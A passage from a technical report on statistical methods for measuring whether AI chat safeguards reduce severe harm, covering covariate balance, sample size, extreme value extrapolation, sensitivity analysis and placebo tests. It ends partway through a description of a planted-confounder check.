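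The lowest possible error rate in predicting the treatment from the embedding, R, limits how much overlap can remain. The share of texts with propensity scores between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. For example, if a classifier predicts from the embedding whether a conversation had the safeguard and is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of conversations can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

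Embedding whole transcripts would cause poor overlap, because the text of a refusal shows that the model refused. An analyst can avoid this by embedding only the text from before the safeguard acted. If overlap is still poor, the safeguard probably responds very predictably to the prompt. Trying to restore overlap by removing everything in the embedding that predicts the safeguard would also remove confounders, because they predict the treatment too, as Neubrander and colleagues note.

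### Checking balance among high-risk conversations

After weighting, analysts usually check that each covariate has a similar mean in the two groups. Equal means are weak evidence that the weights are right, because a correct propensity score balances every function of the covariates, including the share of cases above any cut-off and the share with any combination of traits. Sant'Anna, Song and Xu (2020) emphasise this broader balance in *Covariate Distribution Balance via Propensity Scores*.

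The following invented balance table shows two weighted groups that pass the usual check.

| | With the safeguard | Without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moderation score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean number of earlier flags | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Signs of vulnerability | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Questions about medication | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| **High-risk cases** | | |
| Moderation score above 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
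| Ten or more earlier flags | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Vulnerable and asking about medication | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The first four rows match exactly, but the group with the safeguard has six times as many vulnerable users asking about medication. Suppose the safeguard has no effect, and 10% of these users' conversations about medication end in severe harm, compared with 0.05% of all other conversations. The rate of severe harm would then be 0.11% with the safeguard and 0.06% without it.

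Even when the table includes the high-risk rows, the usual standard can miss an imbalance in them. A common rule of thumb accepts differences of less than 0.1 standard deviations, so it would accept shares of 0.6% and 0.1%, which differ by only 0.085 standard deviations. For rare groups, the ratio of the shares and the number of conversations behind each are more informative.

#### Balancing quantiles

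Beręsewicz (2023), in *Survey calibration for causal inference*, proposes a simple way to balance more than the mean of each covariate. The method adds variables that indicate whether a case falls below chosen quantiles of the covariate, such as the nine deciles, and balances those too. In a simulation where the propensity model was wrong, the true effect was 10 at every quantile of the outcome. Balancing the means alone overestimated the effect at the 0.90 quantile by 10.6 on average, giving an estimate about twice the true effect. Balancing means and deciles reduced the bias to 2.6, and balancing deciles alone reduced it to −0.4.

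The improvement is sometimes smaller. In another of Beręsewicz's simulations, adding deciles reduced the bias at the 0.90 quantile from 3.7 to 0.8 but made the estimates much more variable, so the typical error fell only from 5.1 to 4.6. In data on American retirement plans, adding deciles changed the estimated effect on financial assets at the 0.90 quantile only from $21,053 to $20,980.

None of these tests goes above the 0.90 quantile of the outcome. Deciles of the covariates would also miss the imbalance in earlier flags, because more than 90% of accounts in both groups have none. To study severe harm, the analyst should add much higher cut-offs, such as ten or more flags, and important combinations of traits.

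#### Balancing whole distributions

Other methods avoid choosing cut-offs by comparing the whole distribution of the covariates. In *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions*, Huling and Mak (2022) measure imbalance with the energy distance. This is twice the average distance between a case in the weighted group and a case in the full sample, minus the average distance between two cases in the weighted group and minus the average distance between two cases in the full sample. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Their method finds the weights that minimize this distance, but an analyst can also use the distance to check weights from any other source. In their simulations of average effects, weights with a smaller energy distance generally gave smaller errors.

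Rare groups have little influence on the energy distance. For a single yes-or-no trait on a standardised scale, the distance is twice the squared difference between the trait's shares in the log and the weighted group, divided by the trait's standard deviation. Suppose a rare trait occurs in 0.2% of the log and 0.4% of the weighted group, while a common trait occurs in 50% of the log and 52% of the weighted group. The common trait contributes about nine times as much to the distance, even though the rare trait is twice as common in the weighted group as in the log.

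Sant'Anna and colleagues use a related idea to estimate the propensity score itself. In Beręsewicz's simulation, the three versions of their method had biases between 4.3 and 10.5 at the 0.90 quantile, so aiming to balance whole distributions did not reliably remove the bias in the upper tail.

Huling and Mak note that weights could emphasise the regions where the expected outcome is most pronounced, but analysts rarely know where those regions are. For severe harm, the exceedance regression gives at least a rough idea. The analyst can use it to rank all conversations by their predicted risk without the safeguard, then compare the weighted share of each group that falls in the riskiest 1% and 0.1%. Within the riskiest 1%, the analyst should also compare the groups' topics, earlier flags and signs of vulnerability, since the regression may overstate or understate how much some of these matter.

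If the groups differ, the analyst can add the unbalanced trait or combination to the propensity model and recalculate the weights. This won't work if the groups overlap too little among the riskiest conversations.

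## When severe cases are few: sample size and extreme value methods

Even a log that records every confounder can contain too few severe cases to show whether a safeguard prevented any. Before paying for a judge to score conversations, an analyst can calculate how many the comparison needs. For some outcomes, the moderately severe cases can also help estimate the rarest ones.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

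Suppose a safeguard halves the severe rate from 76 to 38 per 100,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs this many conversations in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the severe rates without and with the safeguard. The estimated difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of this. The required sample is about 62,000 conversations per group, if they are independent and equally weighted. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more conversations.

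| Reduction in severe harm | Severe cases without the safeguard | Severe cases with it | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17 | 4 | 23,000 |
| 50% | 47 | 24 | 62,000 |
| 25% | 220 | 165 | 289,000 |
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,341 | 1,960,000 |

The ability to detect a drop in severe harm depends much more on the number of severe cases than on the number of conversations. Detecting a halving takes roughly 47 cases in the group without the safeguard, whether the harm is rare or common. If mild harm falls from 4.9% to 2.45% of conversations, about 920 conversations per group are enough. A log large enough to detect a halving of mild harm can therefore be nearly 70 times too small to detect a halving of severe harm.

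With very few cases, the analyst should use an exact test, because the formula assumes a bell curve. If two equal groups have 12 and 4 severe cases, the apparent reduction is two-thirds, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Finding no severe cases is also weak evidence. After 10,000 conversations without one, the true rate could be as high as 30 per 100,000, because the upper 95% confidence limit is about three divided by the number of conversations.

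#### Unequal weights and repeated users

The required sample size grows in proportion to the variance of the estimate. In the earlier example of Firpo's estimator, heavily weighted severe cases made the variance of the estimated severe rate without the safeguard 2.2 times that of an unweighted sample of the same size. An analyst planning a similar study would need 2.2 times as many conversations without the safeguard for the same precision.

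Weights can also reduce the variance. In the same example, the variance in the group with the safeguard was nearly 40% lower than in an unweighted sample. High-risk conversations made up 43% of that group but only 20% of conversations on the platform, so the group contained extra severe cases, each with a small weight.

Repeat users usually matter more. If c is the number of severe conversations from each user, the variance is about (sum of c²) ÷ (sum of c) times what it would be if conversations were independent. Suppose 40 users have one severe conversation each and another user has 36. The factor is 1,336 ÷ 76, or about 18, so the number of conversations needed rises from 62,000 to about 1.1 million.

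The standard error in Kireyev's GPT-3.5 Turbo sample increased 6.55-fold, and offsetting that would take about 43 times as many conversations (6.55²), or 2.7 million per group. That sample had unusually persistent users and did not measure harm, so the figure illustrates how large the requirement could be but does not predict it for other studies. The extra conversations would also have to come from new users, since more conversations from the same people would add little information.

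### Scoring more of the risky conversations

A large operator may have millions of conversations but can afford to have a careful judge, human or automated, read only some of them. Reading a larger share of the risky ones makes better use of the budget. Pinterest samples content this way to measure policy violations.

Suppose each group has a million conversations and the budget covers 20,000 readings per group. A cheap screening model marks 5% of the conversations as risky, including 80% of the severe cases.

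| | Conversations | Severe cases | Conversations read | Severe cases found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 50,000 | 608 | 10,000 | 122 | 5 |
| Not marked | 950,000 | 152 | 10,000 | 1.6 | 95 |

Each conversation is weighted by one over its chance of selection, so the weighted total is correct on average. A simple random sample of 20,000 would find only about 15 severe cases. This design finds eight times as many, but the standard error of the severe rate falls only from 19 to 13 per 100,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the one or two severe cases in the sample that the screening model missed, because each represents 95 conversations. If the marked conversations included 95% of the severe cases instead of 80%, the standard error would fall to 8.5 per 100,000.

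To estimate a safeguard's effect, the analyst multiplies this sampling weight by the propensity weight. Unlike the propensity model, the screening model can use the whole transcript, including text written after the safeguard acted, because the analyst sets the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly.

A screening model can miss severe cases, as the smaller model in the Claude.ai study probably did, so every conversation needs some chance of being selected for reading. If nobody reads any of the conversations the model discards, the estimated percentage reduction in severe cases is biased unless the model misses the same share of them with and without the safeguard.

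Oversampling reduces the number of readings needed but can't add severe cases to the log. If the judge has already scored the whole log and found only twelve severe cases, the analyst has to wait for more or use information from less severe ones.

### Extrapolating from less extreme outcomes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates very rare outcomes from moderately rare ones. Its most common methods suit outcomes measured in real units with no upper limit, such as the money users lose to scams.

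In a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of outcomes above a large value y is roughly proportional to y^(−1/γ), where γ is the extreme value index. A higher index means a heavier tail. If γ is 0.5, losses above 10y are about a hundredth as common as losses above y. A bell curve has an index of zero, and an outcome with a fixed upper limit cannot have a positive index.

The Hill estimator, from 1975, measures the index by taking every outcome above a high threshold, dividing it by the threshold and averaging the logarithms of the ratios. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, add propensity weights to correct for confounding. For users with the safeguard, their causal Hill estimator is:

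γ₁ = [sum over users with losses above q of ln(Y/q) ÷ e(X)] ÷ (n × a)

Here q is the weighted quantile that a share a of outcomes exceed, and n × a is approximately the total weight above it. Suppose a platform has 1,750 users and q is $1,000, the 0.99 quantile. Five users with the safeguard lost more than that. Three of them lost $1,100, $1,300 and $1,600 and have weights of 5, and the other two lost $2,000 and $3,000 and have weights of 1.25. The logarithms of the ratios of these losses to q are 0.10, 0.26, 0.47, 0.69 and 1.10. Their ordinary average is 0.52, but their weighted average is 0.36, because the two largest losses came from users who were likely to get the safeguard and so have lower weights.

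The analyst then extrapolates from the quantile exceeded by a share a to one exceeded by a much smaller share p:

q(1 − p) ≈ q(1 − a) × (a/p)^γ

Suppose each group has 10,000 equally weighted users. Without the safeguard, 4% of users lose more than $500, and with it, 4% lose more than $400. Let γ be 0.5 in both groups. To estimate the loss that one user in 10,000 exceeds, the analyst multiplies $500 and $400 by (0.04/0.0001)^0.5, which is 20. The results are $10,000 and $8,000, so the estimated QTE at the 0.9999 quantile is −$2,000.

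This estimate is much less certain than the one it was extrapolated from. With 400 users above the threshold, the standard error of each index is about 0.5/√400, or 0.025. Deuber and colleagues prove that the percentage error in an extrapolated quantile is roughly the error in the index multiplied by ln(a/p), which is 6.0 here. Each quantile therefore has a standard error of about 15%, and the 95% interval for the QTE runs from about −$5,800 to +$1,800. At the 0.96 quantile, the estimated reduction of $100 has an interval of roughly $70 to $130.

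Assuming that both groups share the same index would make the extrapolated effect look far more precise, but the effect would then be the $100 reduction multiplied by 20, with no separate evidence about the largest losses.

#### Evidence that it works on heavy tails

Whether extrapolation is justified depends on how many cases lie beyond the target quantile. According to Deuber and colleagues, Yichong Zhang showed that errors in the plain weighted quantile follow a bell curve when this number keeps growing with the sample, but not when it stays fixed. When fewer than one case is expected beyond the target, the plain quantile can be badly biased.

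Deuber and colleagues simulated three heavy-tailed outcomes with 1,000 to 5,000 cases per dataset. They estimated effects at quantiles beyond which they expected five cases, one case, or fewer than one. Their method had the lowest mean squared error in almost every setting. Zhang's confidence intervals, which use the plain quantile, worked quite well with five expected cases but could miss the true effect far too often at more extreme quantiles.

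They also estimated how college affects the hourly wages of 805 American men at age 30. At the 0.999 quantile, above which fewer than one of these men is expected to earn, their interval was considerably narrower than Zhang's. Their estimated effect also rose steadily from the 0.99 to the 0.999 quantile, while the plain estimates moved up and down. The formula produces a steady rise whenever the group with the higher starting quantile has an index at least as high as the other group's, so the rise is not independent evidence that the effect grows.

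The analyst also has to choose where the tail begins. A high threshold leaves few cases, which makes the index estimate noisy, but a low one includes ordinary cases that do not follow the tail's pattern. Deuber and colleagues recommend plotting the estimates against the number of cases above the threshold and choosing the threshold from the first stretch where the estimates are stable. In the wage data, this led them to use the top 85 cases.

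#### When the worst cases have a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the worst outcomes continue the pattern of the less extreme ones. This assumption is a serious weakness when studying safeguards, because a safeguard may stop moderate harm without stopping severe harm.

Suppose that without a safeguard, 400 of 10,000 users lose more than $500, and four of them lose more than $5,000. Losses above $500 have an extreme value index of 0.5. Amateurs cause the 396 smaller losses, and organised criminals cause the four larger ones. The safeguard prevents half of the smaller losses and none of the larger ones. The 0.9999 quantile is $10,000 with or without the safeguard, so the true quantile treatment effect (QTE) there is zero.

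With the safeguard, 202 users (2.02%) still lose more than $500, and the Hill estimator gives an average index of 0.523. Extrapolating from the top 2.02% in each group gives about $8,000 with the safeguard and $10,000 without it. The analyst would report a 20% reduction in the largest losses, although the safeguard prevented none of them.

A plot of the index would probably not reveal the error. The index rises to 0.63 for losses above $2,000, but only about 15 users with the safeguard lose that much, so its standard error is 0.16. Reading the four largest cases would probably be more informative.

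### What newer methods add

#### Light tails

The causal Hill estimator can do badly when the tail is not heavy. Li and Castro-Camilo use the generalised Pareto distribution, which allows heavy, light and bounded tails. They combine the weighted data below a high threshold with the tail model above it and solve one equation for the quantile, instead of estimating an index and then extrapolating. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in simulations with 1,000 cases per dataset.

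| Outcome | Cases expected beyond the quantile | Causal Hill | Plain weighted quantile | Joint equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, based on Student's t | 5 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Heavy tail, based on Student's t | 0.7 | 69.5 | 53.3 | 38.9 |
| Heavy tail, based on a Fréchet distribution | 0.7 | 36.8 | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Light tail, based on a bell curve | 5 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Light tail, based on a bell curve | 0.7 | 15.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

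On the light tail, extrapolating with the causal Hill estimator had about four times the error of the plain quantile at the more extreme level. It was also less accurate than the plain quantile in one of the heavy-tailed cases, so a heavy tail doesn't guarantee that extrapolation will help. The joint equation had the smallest error in every row, but it was biased in the Fréchet case, where its estimates averaged 16.5 too low.

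Li and Castro-Camilo's study of Alpine rainfall shows how much the choice of method can matter. At Landeck, the estimated change in the 0.99 quantile of seasonal maximum rainfall over seven days was a rise of 3.0 mm using the joint equation, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 4.4 mm, but a fall of 0.2 mm using the plain weighted method. The joint estimates are negative at six of the 23 stations, and three of those have intervals entirely below zero, although Li and Castro-Camilo describe the estimates as consistently positive.

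#### An arbitrary zero

Adding the same amount to every outcome should not change a QTE, but it changes the causal Hill estimate, which depends on ratios. In the example with starting quantiles of $500 and $400, adding $1,000 to every loss would change the estimated effect from −$2,000 to about −$1,160. Unlike money, many harm scores have no natural zero, so the estimate would depend on an arbitrary choice of where the scale starts.

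Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, solve this by using differences between outcomes to estimate both the index and the extreme quantile. Their extrapolation starts from two quantiles, exceeded by shares a and b:

q(1 − p) ≈ q(1 − a) + [q(1 − b) − q(1 − a)] × [(a/p)^γ − 1] ÷ [(a/b)^γ − 1]

Suppose 4% of users lose more than $500 and 1% lose more than $1,000. With γ at 0.5, the estimated 0.9999 quantile is 500 + 500 × 19 ÷ 1, or $10,000. If every loss rises by $1,000, the estimate becomes 1,500 + 500 × 19 ÷ 1, or $11,000, so it correctly rises by the same amount. The other group's estimate also rises by $1,000, so the QTE doesn't change.

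The correction accounts only for a constant added to every score. Squaring every score preserves their order but doubles the index, so a severity scale that only ranks harms has no definite index.

#### Different users and different designs

An operator may want to know which users a safeguard protects from extreme losses. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate how effects at extreme quantiles vary with people's characteristics. In the same American wage survey, the effect of college on very high wages was larger for men in the Northeast and for men with higher test scores, but varied little with family income.

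Their model assumes that high quantiles change linearly with the covariates. This implies that everyone in a treatment group has the same index, so the analyst can estimate it by pooling all of the group's tail cases. In their simulations, pooling gave more stable estimates with small samples or several covariates. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, a few vulnerable users had a much heavier tail than everyone else.

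Extrapolation also works with designs other than propensity weighting. Sasaki and Wang (2024), in *Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects under Endogeneity*, fit a heavy tail to distributions estimated from a regression discontinuity, the design that compares messages just above and below a classifier's threshold. They recommend estimating uncertainty from many subsamples much smaller than the full dataset, because the ordinary bootstrap can perform poorly in the tail. Deuber and colleagues found that a bootstrap worked well in their simulations, but they had no proof of its validity.

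Sasaki and Wang also give a real example of an effect that changes sign in the tail. Earlier studies of an American job training programme emphasised gains at intermediate quantiles of the outcome, but Sasaki and Wang found significant losses at the lowest quantiles, among the most disadvantaged people.

#### Extreme events outside the platform

"Extreme" can also describe the circumstances rather than the outcome. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, study how a treatment changes the average outcome when a large outside shock, such as a hurricane, occurs. They assume the shock is measured and independent of the treatment and the covariates. Since the effect may grow without limit as the shock does, they divide it by a power of the shock's size.

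The estimators were tested on 2,894 real measurements of wave and surge heights off south-west England, with a simulated treatment and outcome. Each estimator used 1,000 measurements, and the reference value came from the rest. The exponents describe how steeply the outcome grows with wave and surge height. The ordinary estimators use only the cases with large shocks and have no tail model.

| Estimator | Wave 2, surge 2 | Wave 1, surge 3 | Wave 2.5, surge 1 | Wave 1.5, surge 1.5 |
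|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tail model, doubly robust | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Tail model, weighting | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary doubly robust | 41.93 | 17.04 | 31.64 | 7.91 |
| Ordinary weighting | 27.34 | 15.68 | 26.06 | 9.46 |

The ordinary estimates are 40 to 320 times the reference value. The tail model's estimates are much closer, but with exponents of 1 and 3 they are more than three times the reference value.

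On a chat platform, this method might suit a sudden event that affects all users alike, such as the publication of a new jailbreak, if the operator could measure the size of the event. It does not estimate a safeguard's effect on the worst 0.1% of conversations, because those are selected by how extreme their outcome is, and the safeguard can change that outcome.

#### Declining to extrapolate

A method can help prevent false precision by giving no answer when its estimates are unstable. *Stop Suppressing the Tail* (Uehara, 2026) calculates the Hill estimate at seven thresholds, from the top 4% to the top 20% of outcomes, and does not extrapolate if the estimates vary too much. It also uses the plain quantile whenever at least one case is expected beyond the target, because always extrapolating gave values 20% to 50% too high where the data were sufficient.

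The treatment in this work is an amount, such as a dose, but the same checks would apply to a safeguard that is on or off. In simulations, the method's average error was 11% lower than that of quantile regression at the 0.999 quantile but 10% higher at the 0.99 quantile. These results support extrapolating only at quantiles too extreme for the available data to give a reliable direct estimate.

The method's check can wrongly rule out extrapolation. On French motor insurance claims, it ruled out extrapolation at every driver age, but a simpler tail model that did extrapolate had 14% lower error than quantile regression at the 0.999 quantile. The check would also miss the organised criminals in the scam example, because it uses the top 4% to 20% of outcomes and the losses they cause are in the top 0.04%.

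### Why most AI harm scores are unsuitable

A score from 0 to 100 cannot have a heavy tail. If the 0.99 quantile is 60 and the Hill estimate is 0.3, extrapolating to the 0.9999 quantile gives 239, which is above the maximum score. Li and Castro-Camilo's model allows an upper limit, but their theory assumes a continuous outcome, and a judge's scores often have only a few levels.

The Hill estimator uses ratios of severity values, which may have no clear meaning when severity is a score, even a finely graded one. Better measures of severity are money lost, the number of people a scam message reached, or the number of accounts a stolen password exposed. These outcomes usually happen outside the chat, so an operator would have to link the log to reports from users, banks or security teams.

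Extrapolation also does not remove confounding. Uehara shows this in a simulation where one covariate affects the treatment and only people with certain values of that covariate are at risk of very large outcomes. Without weighting, the average error in the 0.98 quantile was 1.93, and the estimated effect of a higher dose had the wrong sign. Weighting on the covariate reduced the error to 0.72, so more than a third of it remained even though the analyst had measured the confounder.

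The error in the index was 0.028 with or without weighting. Uehara explains that a population made up of several groups has the same index as the group with the heaviest tail. Confounding changes the proportions of the groups but not which group has the heaviest tail, as long as every group includes people at every treatment level.

An accurate index doesn't make the extreme quantile accurate, because extrapolation carries over any confounding in the starting quantile. Suppose a useless safeguard mostly reaches high-risk users, so that large losses are four times as common with it as without it. If the index γ is 0.5, every high quantile will be twice as large with the safeguard. If extrapolation multiplies the starting quantiles by 20, $500 without the safeguard and $1,000 with it become $10,000 and $20,000, and the false effect grows from $500 to $10,000. Omitting a trait because it doesn't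 predict mean harm could cause this error.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on the type of outcome and the number of severe cases. The cut-offs of 30 and 100 below are rough judgements. They are numbers of severe cases in each group, assuming that each case comes from a different user and no single weight dominates.

| Outcome | Cases available | Main result |
|---|---|---|
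| A few severity levels, or any score without real units | Any number | Exceedance probability, with an exact interval if cases are few |
| A measured quantity, such as money | At least 30 beyond the target quantile | Plain weighted quantile |
| A measured quantity | Fewer than 30 beyond the target, but at least 100 above a lower threshold | Plain quantile at a less extreme level, with extrapolation as a secondary result |
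| A measured quantity | Fewer than 100 above any threshold that is clearly in the tail | Exceedance probability at a fixed amount, with no extrapolation |

Extrapolation should also be used only if the estimated index is stable across thresholds in both groups and there is reason to think that the safeguard acts on the worst cases in the same way as on moderate ones. If it may act differently on the worst cases, an interval for the effect on the severe rate that includes both a large benefit and no benefit is more useful than a precise extrapolated effect.

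## Testing the estimate for hidden confounders

Weighting, covariate selection and tail models all rely on the log containing every confounder, and an analyst can't verify this from the log. The analyst can, however, calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result, and check whether the method finds an effect where the true effect is zero. These checks have to cover severe harm separately, because an estimate that is robust for the mean can be fragile in the tail.

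### Rosenbaum's Γ

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis starts with matched pairs, such as two similar conversations of which only one had the safeguard. The odds of getting the safeguard are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* defines Γ as the largest factor by which these odds can differ between two cases with the same measured covariates. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. The analyst raises Γ and recalculates the worst-case p-value until the effect is no longer significant.

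When the outcome is severe harm, only pairs with exactly one severe conversation affect the result. Suppose there are 30 such pairs, and in 22 of them the severe conversation happened without the safeguard. If the safeguard did nothing and there were no hidden confounder, a split at least this favourable would occur 0.8% of the time. A hidden confounder could raise the chance that the severe conversation is the one without the safeguard from a half to Γ/(1 + Γ). At a Γ of about 1.3, the probability of such a split reaches 5%. With 300 pairs split in the same proportion, it reaches 5% at a Γ of about 2.2. Results for severe harm therefore look fragile partly because there are few cases.

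Kireyev calculated Γ for the effect of refusals on whether users write again. He treated values of 3 or more as strong and values below 1.5 as suggestive. Six of the 13 main combinations of model and sample reached 3 with at least one way of matching prompts. The highest value was 6.34, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

A high Γ can still be misleading. When Kireyev matched GPT-4o-mini's general traffic on moderation scores alone, refusals appeared to reduce further messages by 13.1 percentage points, with a Γ of 4.94. The main method, which also adjusts for what the prompts were about, gave a reduction of 1.0 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The content of the prompts was apparently a strong confounder in the first estimate.

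The Γ needed to overturn a result also depends on the outcome, even within one dataset. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus* studied whether people buy the same things as the person they eat with. The Γ needed was 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink but 7.22 for a condiment with lunch.

Rosenbaum's method limits the largest hidden bias in any matched set. Wu and Li (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies*, argue that this is too pessimistic when a few sets may have exceptionally large biases. They limit quantiles of the biases instead, so an analyst could allow, say, 10% of the sets to exceed the limit. This helps less with severe harm, because if only 30 of 30,000 pairs determine the result, large biases in those 30 pairs (0.1%) could explain all of it.

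### Limiting the error in the weights

For weighted estimates, analysts usually use a related limit, Λ, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Γ limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two cases, while Λ limits how much each case's true odds can differ from the odds its measured covariates imply. At Λ = 2, knowing the hidden confounder could at most double or halve the implied odds. The weight of a conversation with the safeguard can then range from 1 + (1 − e)/(2e) to 1 + 2(1 − e)/e, where e is its estimated propensity score.

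A simple way to find the range of possible effects is to try every set of weights within these limits. But many such sets are impossible. For example, a set of weights might imply that two-thirds of some group had the safeguard when the log shows that half did. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, prove that one extra constraint is enough to get the narrowest correct range:

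1. Calculate Λ/(Λ + 1), which is 2/3 when Λ is 2.
2. Estimate that quantile of the outcome for each case from its covariates.
3. Find the weights that give the largest possible mean outcome, while keeping the total weight and the weighted average of the predicted quantiles the same as in the original analysis.
4. Repeat with the 1/(Λ + 1) quantile to find the smallest possible mean.

If the quantile predictions are poor, the range is too wide in large samples rather than too narrow.

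Dorn and Guo applied this to the wages of 668 American craftsmen and labourers. Union membership raised log wages by an estimated 0.23, and the effect was still significant at Λ = 2. To judge whether 2 was a plausible limit, they left out measured covariates one at a time and checked how much each man's odds of membership changed. Leaving out race changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.4, and living in the South was the only covariate whose omission changed any man's odds by a factor of 2 or more.

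#### Applying the limit to severe harm

An exceedance indicator is 1 for a severe conversation and 0 for any other. Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees assume a continuous outcome, but *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (Dorn, Guo and Kallus, 2021) gives exact formulas for yes-or-no outcomes. At Λ = 2, the predicted 2/3 quantile of the indicator is 0 for every conversation with less than a one in three chance of being severe. If every conversation in the log is below that threshold, the quantile constraint has no effect, and the analyst only has to keep the total weight fixed.

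Suppose half of 100,000 conversations had a safeguard and there are no measured confounders, so every conversation has a weight of 2. Among the 50,000 without the safeguard, 10,000 score 10 and 50 score 90. Among the 50,000 with it, 2,500 score 10 and 30 score 90. All others score 0.

| | Without the safeguard | With it | Estimated effect | Possible effects at Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.09 | 0.55 | −1.54 | −2.72 to −0.74 |
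| Severe cases per 100,000 | 100 | 60 | −40 | −105 to +15 |
| 0.9992 quantile | 90 | 10 | −80 | −80, 0 or +80 |

At Λ = 2, each weight can lie between 1.5 and 3. The 30 severe conversations with the safeguard could therefore represent 45 to 90 cases per 100,000, and the 50 without it could represent 75 to 150. The safeguard's effect could then range from 105 fewer severe cases per 100,000 to 15 more. A hidden confounder of this strength could account for the entire reduction in severe harm, but for at most half of the apparent reduction in average harm.

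The range for severe harm is −105 to +15 with the constraint on the total weight and −170 to +70 without it. Neither range accounts for sampling error, which would widen the first to about −150 to +53.

Λ has to reach the ratio of the two averages, after any adjustment, before the true effect could be zero. This rule holds when harmful outcomes are uncommon and the ratio is similar across groups of users. In the example, the ratio is 3.8 for the mean and only 1.7 for severe harm. Reporting 3.8 for "the effect of the safeguard" would make the evidence on severe harm look much stronger than it is.

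#### Choosing a plausible limit for the tail

A value of Λ that seems large enough for ordinary users can be far too small for those at greatest risk. In the earlier example of a rare trait, 90% of users with the trait had the safeguard, compared with 50% of the others. If the trait is missing from the log, the true odds of having the safeguard differ from the estimated odds by less than 2% for 99% of users. For the remaining 1%, who account for half of the severe harm, the odds differ by a factor of nearly 9.

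To find a plausible limit, the analyst should therefore do what Dorn and Guo did with race and region, but look at the change in odds among severe cases and among users with the highest predicted risk. This benchmark is only a guide, since the missing confounder may be stronger than any measured one.

Other methods measure the hidden bias differently. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2020) derives limits on quantile effects among people with the same covariates. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends Λ to effects on whole distributions and to treatments that vary in amount or over time.

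*Sensitivity Analysis in Unconditional Quantile Effects* (Martínez-Iriarte, 2023) plots how much hidden selection a conclusion can withstand at each quantile. Such a plot would be useful for showing where a safeguard's apparent benefit becomes fragile, but this version has drawbacks for studying severe harm. It estimates the effect of extending a treatment to more people, and it excludes the most extreme quantiles. If the treatment reaches another 5% of users, the method covers only the quantiles between 0.05 and 0.95. It also measures selection by the largest gap between two distribution functions. A gap of one percentage point would be small near the median, but if one in a thousand conversations is severe, that gap is ten times the severe rate.

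### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect where the safeguard can't have one. If the analysis still finds an effect, something else must be causing it.

- **A period before the safeguard.** The analyst compares users who later got the safeguard with those who didn't, using their harm scores from the month before launch. The covariates must come from before that month. If the propensity model includes flags that the accounts received during the month, the weights will balance the placebo outcome and hide the problem.
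- **An outcome the safeguard cannot affect.** For a filter on weapons requests, this could be severe emotional dependence on the chatbot. The outcome should share the suspected confounders, such as a history of misuse or distress. The test fails if the filter drives users away, because that would reduce every kind of harm on the platform.
- **A group the safeguard never reached.** A company may run a classifier everywhere but let it block messages only in some countries. In the other countries, the analyst can compare conversations that the classifier would have blocked with similar ones it would have allowed. Any difference left after adjustment is a sign of confounding.

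Each test should compare means, severe rates and, where the scores allow it, high quantiles. In the earlier example where errors in the mean cancelled, a pre-launch placebo test would have found no effect on the mean but a false effect of 97 points at the 0.99 quantile.

Passing a placebo test for severe harm is often weak evidence against hidden confounding. Suppose two equally large groups have 30 severe cases between them before launch, and a hidden confounder makes severe harm 1.5 times as common in one group. An exact test would detect the difference only about 18% of the time. Even 15 cases in each group would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.46 to 2.2. If the main estimate is that the safeguard halved severe harm, this placebo test can't rule out that the groups already differed by that much. The analyst should therefore report the placebo effect with its confidence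 interval, not just whether it was significant.

*Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, which compares two prostate cancer drugs, shows that these checks can disagree. Its 26 significant effects had an average Γ of only 1.14, so a very weak hidden confounder could have made a typical one insignificant. The study still concluded that any bias was small, because its placebo tests supported the result and a different method gave similar estimates. That reasoning is sound if the placebo tests were precise enough to detect a weak confounder. Placebo tests on a few dozen severe cases are not that precise.

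### Planting a confounder in the log

Another check is to create a confounder of known strength and see whether the analysis can deal with it. Nobody appears to have published such a test for severe harm in a chat log, but an operator could run one as follows:

1. Keep the log's real covariates and its record of who had the safeguard, but set aside the real harm scores.
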